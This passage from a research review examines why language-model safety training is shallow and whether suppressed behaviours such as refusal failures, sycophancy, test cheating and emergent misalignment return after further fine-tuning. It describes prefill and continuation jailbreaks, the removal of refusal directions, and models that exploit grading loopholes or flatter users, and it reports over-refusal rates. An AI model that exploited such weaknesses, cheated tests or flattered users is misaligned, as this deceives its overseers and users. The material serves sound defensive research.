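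An attacker can exploit this with a prefill attack, which supplies the first words of the reply, such as "Sure, here is how". The model then continues from a point that safety training barely affected. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* that models rarely start refusing later in a reply. Given 800 queries from six kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct began a refusal within the first five tokens 478 times and after that only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two.

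In a more recent paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues examined what remains of the base model later in a reply. They counted "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does at the same position. When the reply to a harmful prompt already had a harmful opening, they found about 45 such tokens at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on. For harmless instructions, the counts were about 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and few were harmful words.

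Bach's team interpret these tokens as a sign that safety training is unfinished, because later positions receive a weaker training signal. The counts don't clearly support this, since they are highest at the early positions, where training had the most effect. Any difference between two models also produces some base-favoured tokens, because a token can only gain probability if another loses it. The comparison also used a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the formatting differences may come from the version change or general assistant training.

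The team's interventions are better evidence that later positions matter. When they lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens throughout each reply, the success rate of a four-token prefill attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then added a similar penalty to training and also trained the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the safety-trained model. Against longer prefills, this cut the attack's success rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on the same model and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On Qwen-3-8B-Instruct, the number of safe replies with explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384, although the penalty contained no reasoning for the model to imitate.

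DPO can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, on average across three models.

### Bypassed features and refusal circuits

Training can also change a model's output without removing the mechanism that produced the old output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) examines how DPO makes a model less toxic. The features that promote toxic text were still present after training, but the model had learned to bypass them.

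Refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that removing this direction largely stops a model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

If refusal can depend on so little of the model, it matters whether some kinds of training spread it over more. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways. The first was SFT on safe answers, the second added reasoning before each answer about why the request was safe or harmful, and the third was ORPO, which combines SFT on preferred answers with a penalty on rejected ones. Comparing the first two comes close to testing the effect of adding reasons to the same training. The table gives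 the share of harmful prompts from two test sets that got a harmful answer, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
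| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning reduced needless refusals in all three models. It also helped a lot on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma, but made little difference on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts unlike the training data. ORPO, the only method with an explicit penalty, had the lowest rate of harmful answers on both tests for every model.

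This result counts against the simple claim that penalties generalise badly, but the training data differed between methods. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team used 11,179 prompts matched to a safety dataset. Its training data therefore probably included many more safety examples and fewer ordinary ones. The team also counted refusals using a list of stock phrases, which could miss a refusal that a reasoning model words differently.

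To locate refusal inside each model, Nguyen and colleagues ran a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the output moved towards compliance. A score of 1 means the swap removed the refusal completely, and a negative score means the component normally makes refusal less likely.

The results don't consistently show suppression concentrated in a few components and reasons spread across many. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal, at −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, a single MLP (a block that processes each token position separately) scored +0.90, so most of the refusal signal depended on one block. ORPO spread the effect more widely. In Gemma, plain SFT and ORPO both distributed refusal fairly evenly, while SFT with reasoning distributed it unevenly.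 In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training.

In every model, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. Reasons seem to change how a model arrives at a refusal, though part of the difference may come from format, because two of the reasoning models consistently wrote out their reasoning before answering. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. Between two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma model, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

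### Learning to stop midway

If models rarely refuse after the first few words, an obvious remedy is to give them practice at it. Yuan's team call their version decoupled refusal training. For each harmful request $q$, they take a safe reply $r$ and a harmful reply $h$, and minimise

$$-\log \pi(r \mid q, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi(\text{"sorry"} \mid q, h_{<t})$$

The first term trains the model to continue with the safe reply after the request and an opening of random length from the harmful reply. The second term trains it to write "sorry" at every position in the harmful reply. Neither term makes the harmful words more likely, because they appear only as input. This is disengagement training, even though the model mostly learns to write a stock apology when it stops.

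On Llama 3 70B, the average success rate of six attacks was 8.8%, compared with 70.6% after standard safety training. General helpfulness was almost the same, at 81.4 compared with 81.9. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the same safe and harmful replies, which allows a rare direct comparison between a penalty and disengagement. DPO only reduced the average success rate to about 61%. The table shows two of the hardest attacks. One hides the request in a programming task, and the other removes the chat formatting so that the model simply continues a text.

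| Training | Programming attack | Continuation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| DPO | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Harmful openings only | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| Both parts | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Practice from one stopping point per example helped against the continuation attack but not the programming attack. The large gain against the programming attack came from practice at every position, which also gives the model far more corrections per example than DPO does. The advantage may therefore come as much from the amount and placement of the training signal as from the idea of turning away.

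But the training also raised needless refusals from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training brought the rate down to 18.0% but raised average attack success to 13.2%. The team measured the drop in refusals on the remaining XSTest questions, so it may not extend to other kinds of harmless request.

Backtracking goes further by discarding the unsafe opening. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a special reset token. When a model produces this token, the serving software deletes everything written so far and shows the user only what follows. They trained the models on examples of unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe reply, and on DPO pairs that favoured a reset after an unsafe opening and discouraged one after a safe opening.

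SFT on these examples did little because the models rarely reset. Llama-3-8B did so on only 0.2% of safety prompts. After DPO, it reset on 49.9% of them and gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model that had SFT and DPO on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. The gain was larger under attack. Prefill attacks succeeded against Llama 2.6% of the time with backtracking and 85.0% without it. AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites long jailbreak prompts, succeeded 37.0% of the time with backtracking, down from 84.0% without it.

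On safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Some of this slowdown came from models resetting after a harmless opening. Zhang's team could recover most of the lost speed by making the reset token slightly less likely, while keeping safety similar. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. The protection depends on someone running the deletion software and preventing users from blocking the token, so it suits a hosted service better than a model that anyone can download. Another method, PEARL, extends this kind of recovery training.

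### Whether surviving features predict a return

When the features that produced a suppressed behaviour survive training, as in Lee's findings, the behaviour can return more easily because the model doesn't have to learn it from nothing. Its return isn't certain, though. A model also needs some representation of harm in order to refuse, so the knowledge that helps it write a harmful answer can also help it stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies, then applied probes to the model's activations at those points. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly the probes could identify it as harmful.

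The inference also has the implausible consequence that a coding assistant that understands programming mistakes is bound to start making them. A model that has learned to reframe a harmful request must also represent the harm it is avoiding. If features survive both kinds of training, their survival doesn't show that suppression is less durable than reframing.

How easily later changes reconnect those features to the output matters more. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmful answers to direct requests rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from zero to 24.7% and 21.4% for the other two models. This is a substantial rebound from apparently harmless data, but the models still gave no harmful answer to about three-quarters of the requests.

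## How rebound and brittle generalisation are measured

No single test can show that a behaviour is gone, because the same model can pass one test and fail another.

### New prompts and follow-up questions

Researchers usually test generalisation by training the behaviour down on some kinds of prompt, then measuring how often it appears on others. He et al. used SFT on general safety examples to treat a model that they had misaligned with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned replies 3.83% of the time on their eight main test prompts. It did so 4.7% of the time on 48 further prompts used in neither training nor the first evaluation, so the low rate wasn't limited to the original eight.

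A model can pass a behavioural test without having lost any knowledge. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes reference models that passed every behavioural test, although they were built to hide facts that their lower layers still encode.

A model may also refuse a request once and then comply when asked again. To test this, a researcher follows each refusal with a second message that rephrases or argues for the request, and counts how often the model complies. The closest test in the sycophancy experiments described below starts from a correct answer instead of a refusal. The evaluator replies "Are you sure?", suggests a wrong answer, and records how often the model changes its answer. Because the evaluator challenges only correct answers, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A follow-up test after refusals has the same weakness unless some of the second messages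 give a good reason to help.

### Estimating behaviour in new domains

Researchers can't test every domain, so it would help if the rate in one domain predicted the rate in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured the same trait in others, such as home repair. The two rates roughly followed

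$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in the new one. The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of domains. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.8, the estimated rate of unsafe answers to home repair questions would be about 31% for a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, and about 62% for a model that gave them to 84%.

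To test the formula, Mukherjee's team fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. $R^2$ was negative in seven of the 50 tests on unsafe answers. The formula is therefore useful for a rough estimate but not for certifying that a model is safe in a domain nobody has tested.

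The team trained these traits in and didn't try to train them out. But if suppression follows a similar pattern, a treatment that leaves more of a behaviour in the training domain will also leave more elsewhere, even if it generalises as well as the alternative. To show that penalties generalise worse than reframing, an experiment would have to find that penalised models show more unwanted behaviour in new domains than reframed models with the same rate in the training domain.

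### Training the model again

In a reactivation test, researchers fine-tune the treated model on a fixed number of new examples and measure the old behaviour during this training. In the related-data version, the examples show the unwanted behaviour itself. The learning rate matters because large enough updates can overwrite almost any earlier training. When He and colleagues tried three learning rates, their ranking of treatments stayed mostly the same, but at the highest rate every treatment did poorly at preventing the old behaviour from returning on the cheating task.

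One way to express the result is as a recovered fraction:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{rate after reactivation} - \text{rate after suppression}}{\text{original rate} - \text{rate after suppression}}$$

Suppose a model flatters users in 60% of its replies, suppression cuts this to 10%, and reactivation raises it to 30%. The flattery rate has regained 20 of the 50 percentage points it lost, so the recovered fraction is 0.4. A fraction of 0 means no rebound, and 1 means the behaviour has fully returned. For the larger cheating model that He's team treated with SFT, the fraction was 0.46 after retraining on cheating and 0.08 after retraining on unrelated reasoning examples.

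The recovered fraction means little if the suppression didn't work. With GRPO alone, Qwen3-4B's cheating rate rose from 71.9% to 74.8%. Further training on unrelated reasoning then brought it down to 5.2%. The formula gives this model a fraction of 24, although its cheating had almost disappeared.

A fraction above 1 doesn't by itself show overshoot either. Reactivation might take the flattering model to 66%, above its original 60%, but the retraining used examples of flattery, which would probably have made any model more flattering. The treated model should be compared with a copy of the original that skips suppression but gets the same retraining. If that copy stays at 60%, the treated model has overshot, whereas if it reaches 75%, suppression gave some lasting protection.

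Researchers often use a model that never learned the behaviour as the control. This comparison can show whether any of the earlier learning remains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. He et al. retrained an ordinary GPT-OSS-20B and their treated models on insecure code. Afterwards, 26.52% of the ordinary model's replies were misaligned, compared with 14.82% for the model treated with SFT. The treated model therefore showed no sign of overshoot, even though it had seen more insecure code in total. For image models, *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned models with a control retrained without the forgotten data. After the same brief retraining, every unlearned model recovered less than the control on handwritten digits but more than the control on celebrity faces.

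Reactivation with unrelated data is closer to what happens to a released model, which a customer might fine-tune for an ordinary purpose. But it is hard to decide what counts as unrelated. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text about the same people or things in a different format didn't restore forgotten information, but text about different ones in the same format did. A researcher who checked only the topic would have called the text that restored the information unrelated. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in networks trained on logical formulas, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back along the path they had taken during erasure.

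A behaviour that has been removed from a model may stay absent through unrelated training and still be easy to restore on purpose. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a model. A single training step on the secret itself brought it back, whereas its probability stayed below 0.3% throughout 50 steps on background text.

### How fast the behaviour returns

Researchers can also count the training steps until the behaviour passes a threshold. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this with a coding model that learned to exploit loopholes in the tests that graded it. The model took 164 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a sustained cheating rate of 25%. When the rate reached about 40%, the researchers switched to complete tests without the loopholes, and cheating fell to 3%. After 80 steps they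 brought back the flawed tests, and the model returned to a 25% cheating rate within 22 steps.

The complete tests rewarded correct programs, so the model had a full alternative to cheating, but it still relapsed quickly. Fast relearning is therefore hard to attribute to penalties alone. The model could also explain the loopholes about as often as before when the researchers asked it about fixed examples of cheating.

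Relearning isn't always fast. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained further without some of its rules. The longer this second phase lasted, the more steps the networks needed to relearn the missing rules. For the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch. Two treatments that use the same kind of signal could therefore differ in durability if one lasts longer than the other.

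### Probes and steering

Researchers can use probes to look for traces of a behaviour without any retraining. They train a probe on the misbehaving model's activations to predict whether an unwanted reply is coming, then apply it unchanged to the treated model. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Researchers should also apply the probe to the original model, because a score above 0.5 may come from something the model had before it was trained to misbehave.

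A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the relevant directions from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Beigi and colleagues removed the directions they associated with exploiting the tests, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed control directions. Accuracy on a separate coding measure fell only from 61% to 59%. But ordinary failures also increased, so those directions weren't specific to cheating.

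In activation steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it writes. If weak steering restores the old behaviour, the model may still be close to producing it. But steering can also create behaviour that a model never learned. Mukherjee and colleagues took the average difference between a misaligned model's activations on unsafe and safe medical answers and added it to an ordinary model, which then gave unsafe advice. A treated model's response to steering is therefore informative only if it needs weaker steering than an untouched model does.

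Probes and relearning tests can also give conflicting results. *Compared to What?* used both on GPT-2 and Qwen3 models after negative preference optimisation, the gentler form of unlearning. Probes could no longer detect the unlearned facts, but the models still relearned them quickly. The GPT-2 comparison is based on only two training runs. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) had more success with a different internal measure, finding a correlation of −0.70 between how accessible the knowledge was before retraining and how many steps it took to recover.

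### A sycophantic model and four treatments

A series of blog posts applied several of these tests to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* used SFT on 3,236 examples of agreeing with users' factual mistakes, which raised the overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. DPO on 3,074 pairs of honest and sycophantic replies then lowered it to 0.268.

DPO worked by most behavioural measures. The model gave up a correct answer after "Are you sure?" 26% of the time, down from 60% and the same as the original model. The improvement also generalised: teaching the model to agree with factual mistakes had raised its rate of praising bad arguments from 3% to 39%, and DPO on factual questions cut that to 4%. However, the model still agreed with suggested wrong answers slightly more often than the original did.

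The internal tests were less reassuring. A probe trained on the sycophantic model had an average AUROC of 0.677 on the DPO model and 0.611 on the original, a modest difference. The blogger then retrained both models on the sycophantic data and measured the gap between their behaviour with and without a user's wrong suggestion. The gap was 0.280 for the DPO model after five steps, but only 0.255 for the original model after 50 steps.

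This shows that DPO didn't return the model to its original state, but not that DPO made it more vulnerable, because the DPO model had already been trained on this material and the original hadn't. Testing for added vulnerability would require a comparison with a sycophantic model that some other method had brought to the same low rate. The blogger also took measurements only every five steps, so the DPO model may have become sycophantic again even sooner than recorded.

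Later posts started from the same sycophantic model and tried other methods. SimPO resembles DPO but has no frozen reference model. IPO, the subject of *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, trains towards a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected replies by minimising

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $m$ is the same margin as in DPO. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* covers GRPO, with a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table shows the results, with two columns for the probe because the blogger later repeated all the probe tests.

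| Model | Overall sycophancy | Switches after "Are you sure?" | Correct without pressure | Probe, first run | Probe, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 25.9% | 61.6% | 0.611 | not given |
| Sycophantic | 0.467 | 60.0% | 48.5% | 0.815 | 0.837 |
| DPO | 0.268 | 26.4% | 57.7% | 0.677 | 0.784 |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 10.4% | 55.8% | 0.429 | 0.676 |
| IPO | 0.281 | 25.7% | 46.6% | 0.365 | 0.538 |
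| GRPO | 0.169 | 8.2% | 53.1% | not tested | 0.665 |

IPO came closest to erasing the old signature, but it left the model no less sycophantic than DPO did and much worse at answering plain questions. Its margin reached 35 when the target was 5, and even the preferred replies became far less likely. GRPO reduced sycophancy the most, although the old probe still worked to some extent. GRPO also made the model hedge on 18.4% of its answers. A surviving signature was therefore a poor guide to which treatment had worked best.

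The probe scores also varied a lot between runs. SimPO's score went from 0.429, worse than guessing, to 0.676. Without a repeat score for the original model, nobody can tell whether GRPO's 0.665 is unusual. The IPO and GRPO posts include no relearning test, so they don't show whether the effects of either method would last longer than DPO's. The series covers one model and one behaviour, some evaluation questions overlapped with the training data, and the blogger never tested whether the signature caused sycophancy. All four methods also used the same honest replies for training, so the series doesn't compare suppression with reframing.

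### Traces of narrow training

Some of what a probe finds in a model organism may come from how researchers made the organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms, including models trained on false facts or bad medical advice. They ran each organism and its original version on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translated that difference into words and used it to steer the organism. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista with investment advice.

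The team gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of organisms with five further queries to the models. An agent that could send 50 queries but had no activation results did so for 39%. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chat assistants, left few or no such traces.

Minder's team think the traces are a form of overfitting, because all the examples in a narrow dataset share the same subject. Adding one piece of ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces substantially, though one model then learned its false facts less well. The sycophancy series used a similarly narrow dataset, so its probe may have detected traces that a habit learned in ordinary training would not leave.

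### Length, data, judges and starting points

Even a well-chosen test can give misleading results if the treatments differ in more than whether they suppress or reframe the behaviour. Reframed replies, for example, are usually much longer than refusals. The safety examples in He's experiment averaged about 300 words, while a stock refusal might have ten. Because SFT learns from every token, the longer reply gives the model many more corrections per example. A placebo that changes the length of replies but not how they handle the behaviour can separate the effect of length from that of reframing, as in an experiment on expressions of distress discussed later.

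The quality of the examples matters too. He and colleagues compared 500 examples from each of three safety datasets and found that replies written by Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed misalignment best. If an experiment compares refusals from an old dataset with reframed answers from a strong recent model, any advantage of the reframed answers may come from the model that wrote them rather than from the reframing.

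Most of these experiments use another model to judge the replies, and judges' results can differ widely. Mukherjee's team graded the same 547,156 answers with two sets of instructions. The share classified as unsafe was 25.4% under one set and 4.3% under the other. The relationship between domains held under both, so a judge can be useful for comparing models even when its absolute rates are unreliable.

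Rebound is more sensitive to the choice of judge. He and colleagues had other models grade replies from the SFT-treated model. Misalignment rose from 3.75% to 17.12% during reactivation according to one judge, but only from 12.05% to 13.28% according to another. Simpler substitutes for judging full replies can be even less reliable. During GRPO training, a check of answer-token probabilities gave a sycophancy gap of about 0.258, but the full evaluation gave 0.027.

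Treated models also rarely have the same rate before reactivation. Suppose the original rate was 60%, one treatment cut it to 2% and another to 10%, and reactivation then added eight percentage points to each. The recovered fraction is slightly higher for the second treatment, at 0.16 compared with 0.14, but on the probit scale the increase is about twice as large for the first. The two measures rank the treatments differently, though neither is wrong.

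Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only models whose starting rates match. Mukherjee's team did this when testing whether unsafe behaviour spreads less if fine-tuning changes only a model's last three layers instead of its first three. They paired models whose rates in the training domain differed by at most two percentage points. Across all pairs, changing the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the rate of unsafe answers in new domains by a median of two points. The median reduction was 28 points among pairs where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain.

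## Whether suppressed behaviour returns after further training

Suppressed behaviour often comes back, at least in part, when a model trains on examples of it again. How much comes back depends heavily on the suppression method, but the methods with lasting effects aren't simply the ones closest to reframing. In the fullest comparison, He and colleagues planted two faults in GPT-OSS-20B, treated each in several ways and then tried to restore it.

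### A fault with a trigger and a fault without one

The first fault is the cheating on multiple-choice questions described earlier. He and colleagues made the cheating examples by inserting a few sentences partway through correct worked solutions. In these sentences the model notices a hint, decides to follow it, and then carries on as if it were still solving the problem. The hints appeared as grading code, metadata, system notes or an expert's supposed opinion. A developer who knows about such hints can target the fault directly, and the researchers did so with 1,000 new hinted questions, each paired with a correct solution.

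The second fault is emergent misalignment. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned replies to eight open-ended prompts 29.5% of the time. For instance, it suggested expired medication to a user who mentioned being bored. This fault has no hint to target, so the researchers treated it with 500 general questions on subjects such as reporting tax fraud or coping with relationship trouble. The example replies acknowledged the user's situation, explained the legal and ethical issues, and gave practical advice. SFT on these replies is closer to reframing than to suppression, although the replies don't address the insecure code that caused the fault.

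### Practice at recovering from a bad start

He et al. compared standard methods with one of their own, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). PEARL addresses a gap in GRPO, which trains a model only on answers it writes itself. Once the model mostly behaves well, nearly all of those answers are good, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. Retraining on bad examples then pushes it back towards such starts. This argument builds on earlier work on shallow alignment.

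PEARL begins by sampling 50 replies to each prompt from the misbehaving model and saving the bad ones. An optional round of SFT follows. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt from three starting points. One is the prompt alone, and the other two add the opening of a saved bad reply, cut off at a random point. The model writes several continuations from each starting point, and the grader scores only the new text. The advantage of continuation $i$ from prompt $x$ with opening $p$ is

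$$A^{(i)}_{x,p} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r^{(i)} - \mu_{x,p}}{\sigma_{x,p}},\; -2,\; 2\right)$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the continuation's score, $\mu_{x,p}$ and $\sigma_{x,p}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point, and "clip" keeps the result between −2 and 2. Because each continuation is compared only with others from the same starting point, a successful recovery from a bad opening can have a large advantage even if replies to the bare prompt score better on average.

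On the cheating task, the grader gives +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one, and PEARL discards any other wrong answer. Without that rule, a random wrong answer would score better than cheating, and training would encourage guessing. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o-mini rates how well each reply fits human values. Both graders reward good replies as well as penalising bad ones, so neither GRPO nor PEARL is pure suppression here. PEARL is closest to disengagement training, because the model has to change course partway through a bad reply, though it learns to do this without imitating an example.

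### Bringing back the cheating

The researchers retrained the treated models on either the original cheating examples or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, half mathematics and half code. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated; before treatment, it cheated 70.3% of the time. The recovered fraction is for retraining on 2,000 cheating examples.

| Treatment | After treatment | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Recovered fraction | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
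|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 0.46 | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | 0.44 | not given |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 0.47 | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 0.29 | 4.1% |

For PEARL, the recovered fraction of the lost cheating is (21.8 − 2.0) / (70.3 − 2.0), or 0.29, compared with nearly half for the other methods. After retraining, the PEARL model still cheated less often (21.8%) than an ordinary GPT-OSS-20B (26.1%). All four treatments held up fairly well against 500 examples, so a shorter test would have made them look more durable and more alike.

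The rebound was almost the same size after SFT as after GRPO, although SFT only showed the model correct solutions while GRPO also penalised the planted answer. The rebound also did not come from models that had merely learned to change the final letter. Among replies with a correct final answer, He's team found that the reasoning still led towards the planted answer in 33% of those from the cheating model, but in no more than 7% after any treatment. This check used only 30 prompts.

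On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of SFT lasted better than that of PEARL. Both models cheated about 7.5% of the time after training on 500 examples of cheating, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated less. Unrelated training also raised the SFT model's cheating rate less, from 3.9% to 4.5%, versus 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did well because its examples addressed the hints directly. That can't be the whole explanation, since SFT used the same kind of examples on GPT-OSS-20B and its effect lasted less well there.

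### Bringing back the broad misalignment

For emergent misalignment, the researchers retrained the models on the 6,000 insecure code examples for up to three passes (18,000 examples in total). The table gives the share of misaligned replies. GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT.

| Treatment | After treatment | After 18,000 insecure-code examples | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
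| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28% | 14.09% | 0.39 |
| SFT on safe replies | 3.83% | 14.82% | 0.43 |
| SFT on secure code | 4.58% | 16.84% | 0.49 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 12.54% | 0.39 |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% | 0.12 |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent is the closest of these treatments to strict suppression, while SFT trained the model on 500 thoughtful replies, but the two models ended within a percentage point of each other. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a penalty and something like reframing, and reframing proved no more durable. The penalty may have had an advantage, though, because it was applied to the same insecure code that the researchers later used to bring the misalignment back. When they penalised the misaligned replies instead, the treatment failed, leaving a misalignment rate of 32.11%.

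OpenAI found that a small amount of training on secure code removes emergent misalignment. The secure-code result here adds to that finding, because the training removed most of the misalignment but about half of what it removed came back.

Prefix-SFT and PEARL both used bad openings from the same saved replies, so exposure to bad openings alone can't explain why PEARL's effect lasted. Prefix-SFT taught one fixed correction sentence followed by a prepared answer, whereas PEARL had the model attempt many recoveries and scored each one. Some of PEARL's advantage also came from sampling three times as many replies per prompt as standard GRPO. In runs without the initial SFT, GRPO ended at 3.22% misaligned and PEARL at 0.12%. Giving GRPO as many samples as PEARL lowered its rate to 1.50%, closing just over half of the gap.

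PEARL's grader was the same model that judged the final replies, so PEARL might have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Three other judges found little sign of this, rating at most 1.38% of its replies as misaligned at any stage of retraining.

Unrelated training barely revived broad misalignment. After the 6,000 reasoning examples, no model's misalignment rate rose by more than 0.13 percentage points, and the SFT model's rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. Cheating was easier to revive this way. On GPT-OSS-20B, its rate roughly doubled for each of the three treatments tested. A developer who sees one fault stay suppressed after harmless fine-tuning therefore can't assume that another will.

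### When SFT looked like the reliable method

In an earlier project on removing planted cheating, the methods ranked differently. SFT removed between 63% and 95% of the cheating in every condition. GRPO and PPO, a related reinforcement learning method, removed between 0% and 98%, depending on the model, the type of cheating and the random seed. DPO had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions.

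The models in that project cheated almost every time, so the answers GRPO sampled for a question usually all got the same score, and the model learned nothing from them. The larger model in He's study still gave some honest answers, which GRPO could reward. On Qwen3-4B, however, GRPO had a similar problem and failed to reduce cheating. With one round of SFT beforehand, the cheating rate fell to 1.3%. PEARL reached 1.6% without SFT because its different starting points gave it a wider range of answers to compare.

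"Reliable" also had a narrower meaning in the earlier project, which mainly measured how much cheating each method removed. Its tests of later training used correct answers and never reintroduced examples of cheating. In these tests, further SFT reduced cheating even more, including in models where the first treatment had failed. SFT can therefore reliably remove a habit yet leave it easy to restore for anyone who has the original data.

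### A theory of why safety training wears off

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason to expect safety training to fade. Models learn from far more text before safety training than during it. Ji's team argue that a disturbance, such as further fine-tuning, will mostly damage what the model learned from the smaller dataset. They call this property elasticity.

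Their formal argument treats a model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate on a dataset indicates how well the model fits it. Suppose a model fits a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $D_2$ and an even smaller set of new data $D_3$. The theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

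$\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining and alignment data, and they rise as the model's fit gets worse. $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji's team compare this to pulling on a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end, where nearly all the stretching happens in the weak one.

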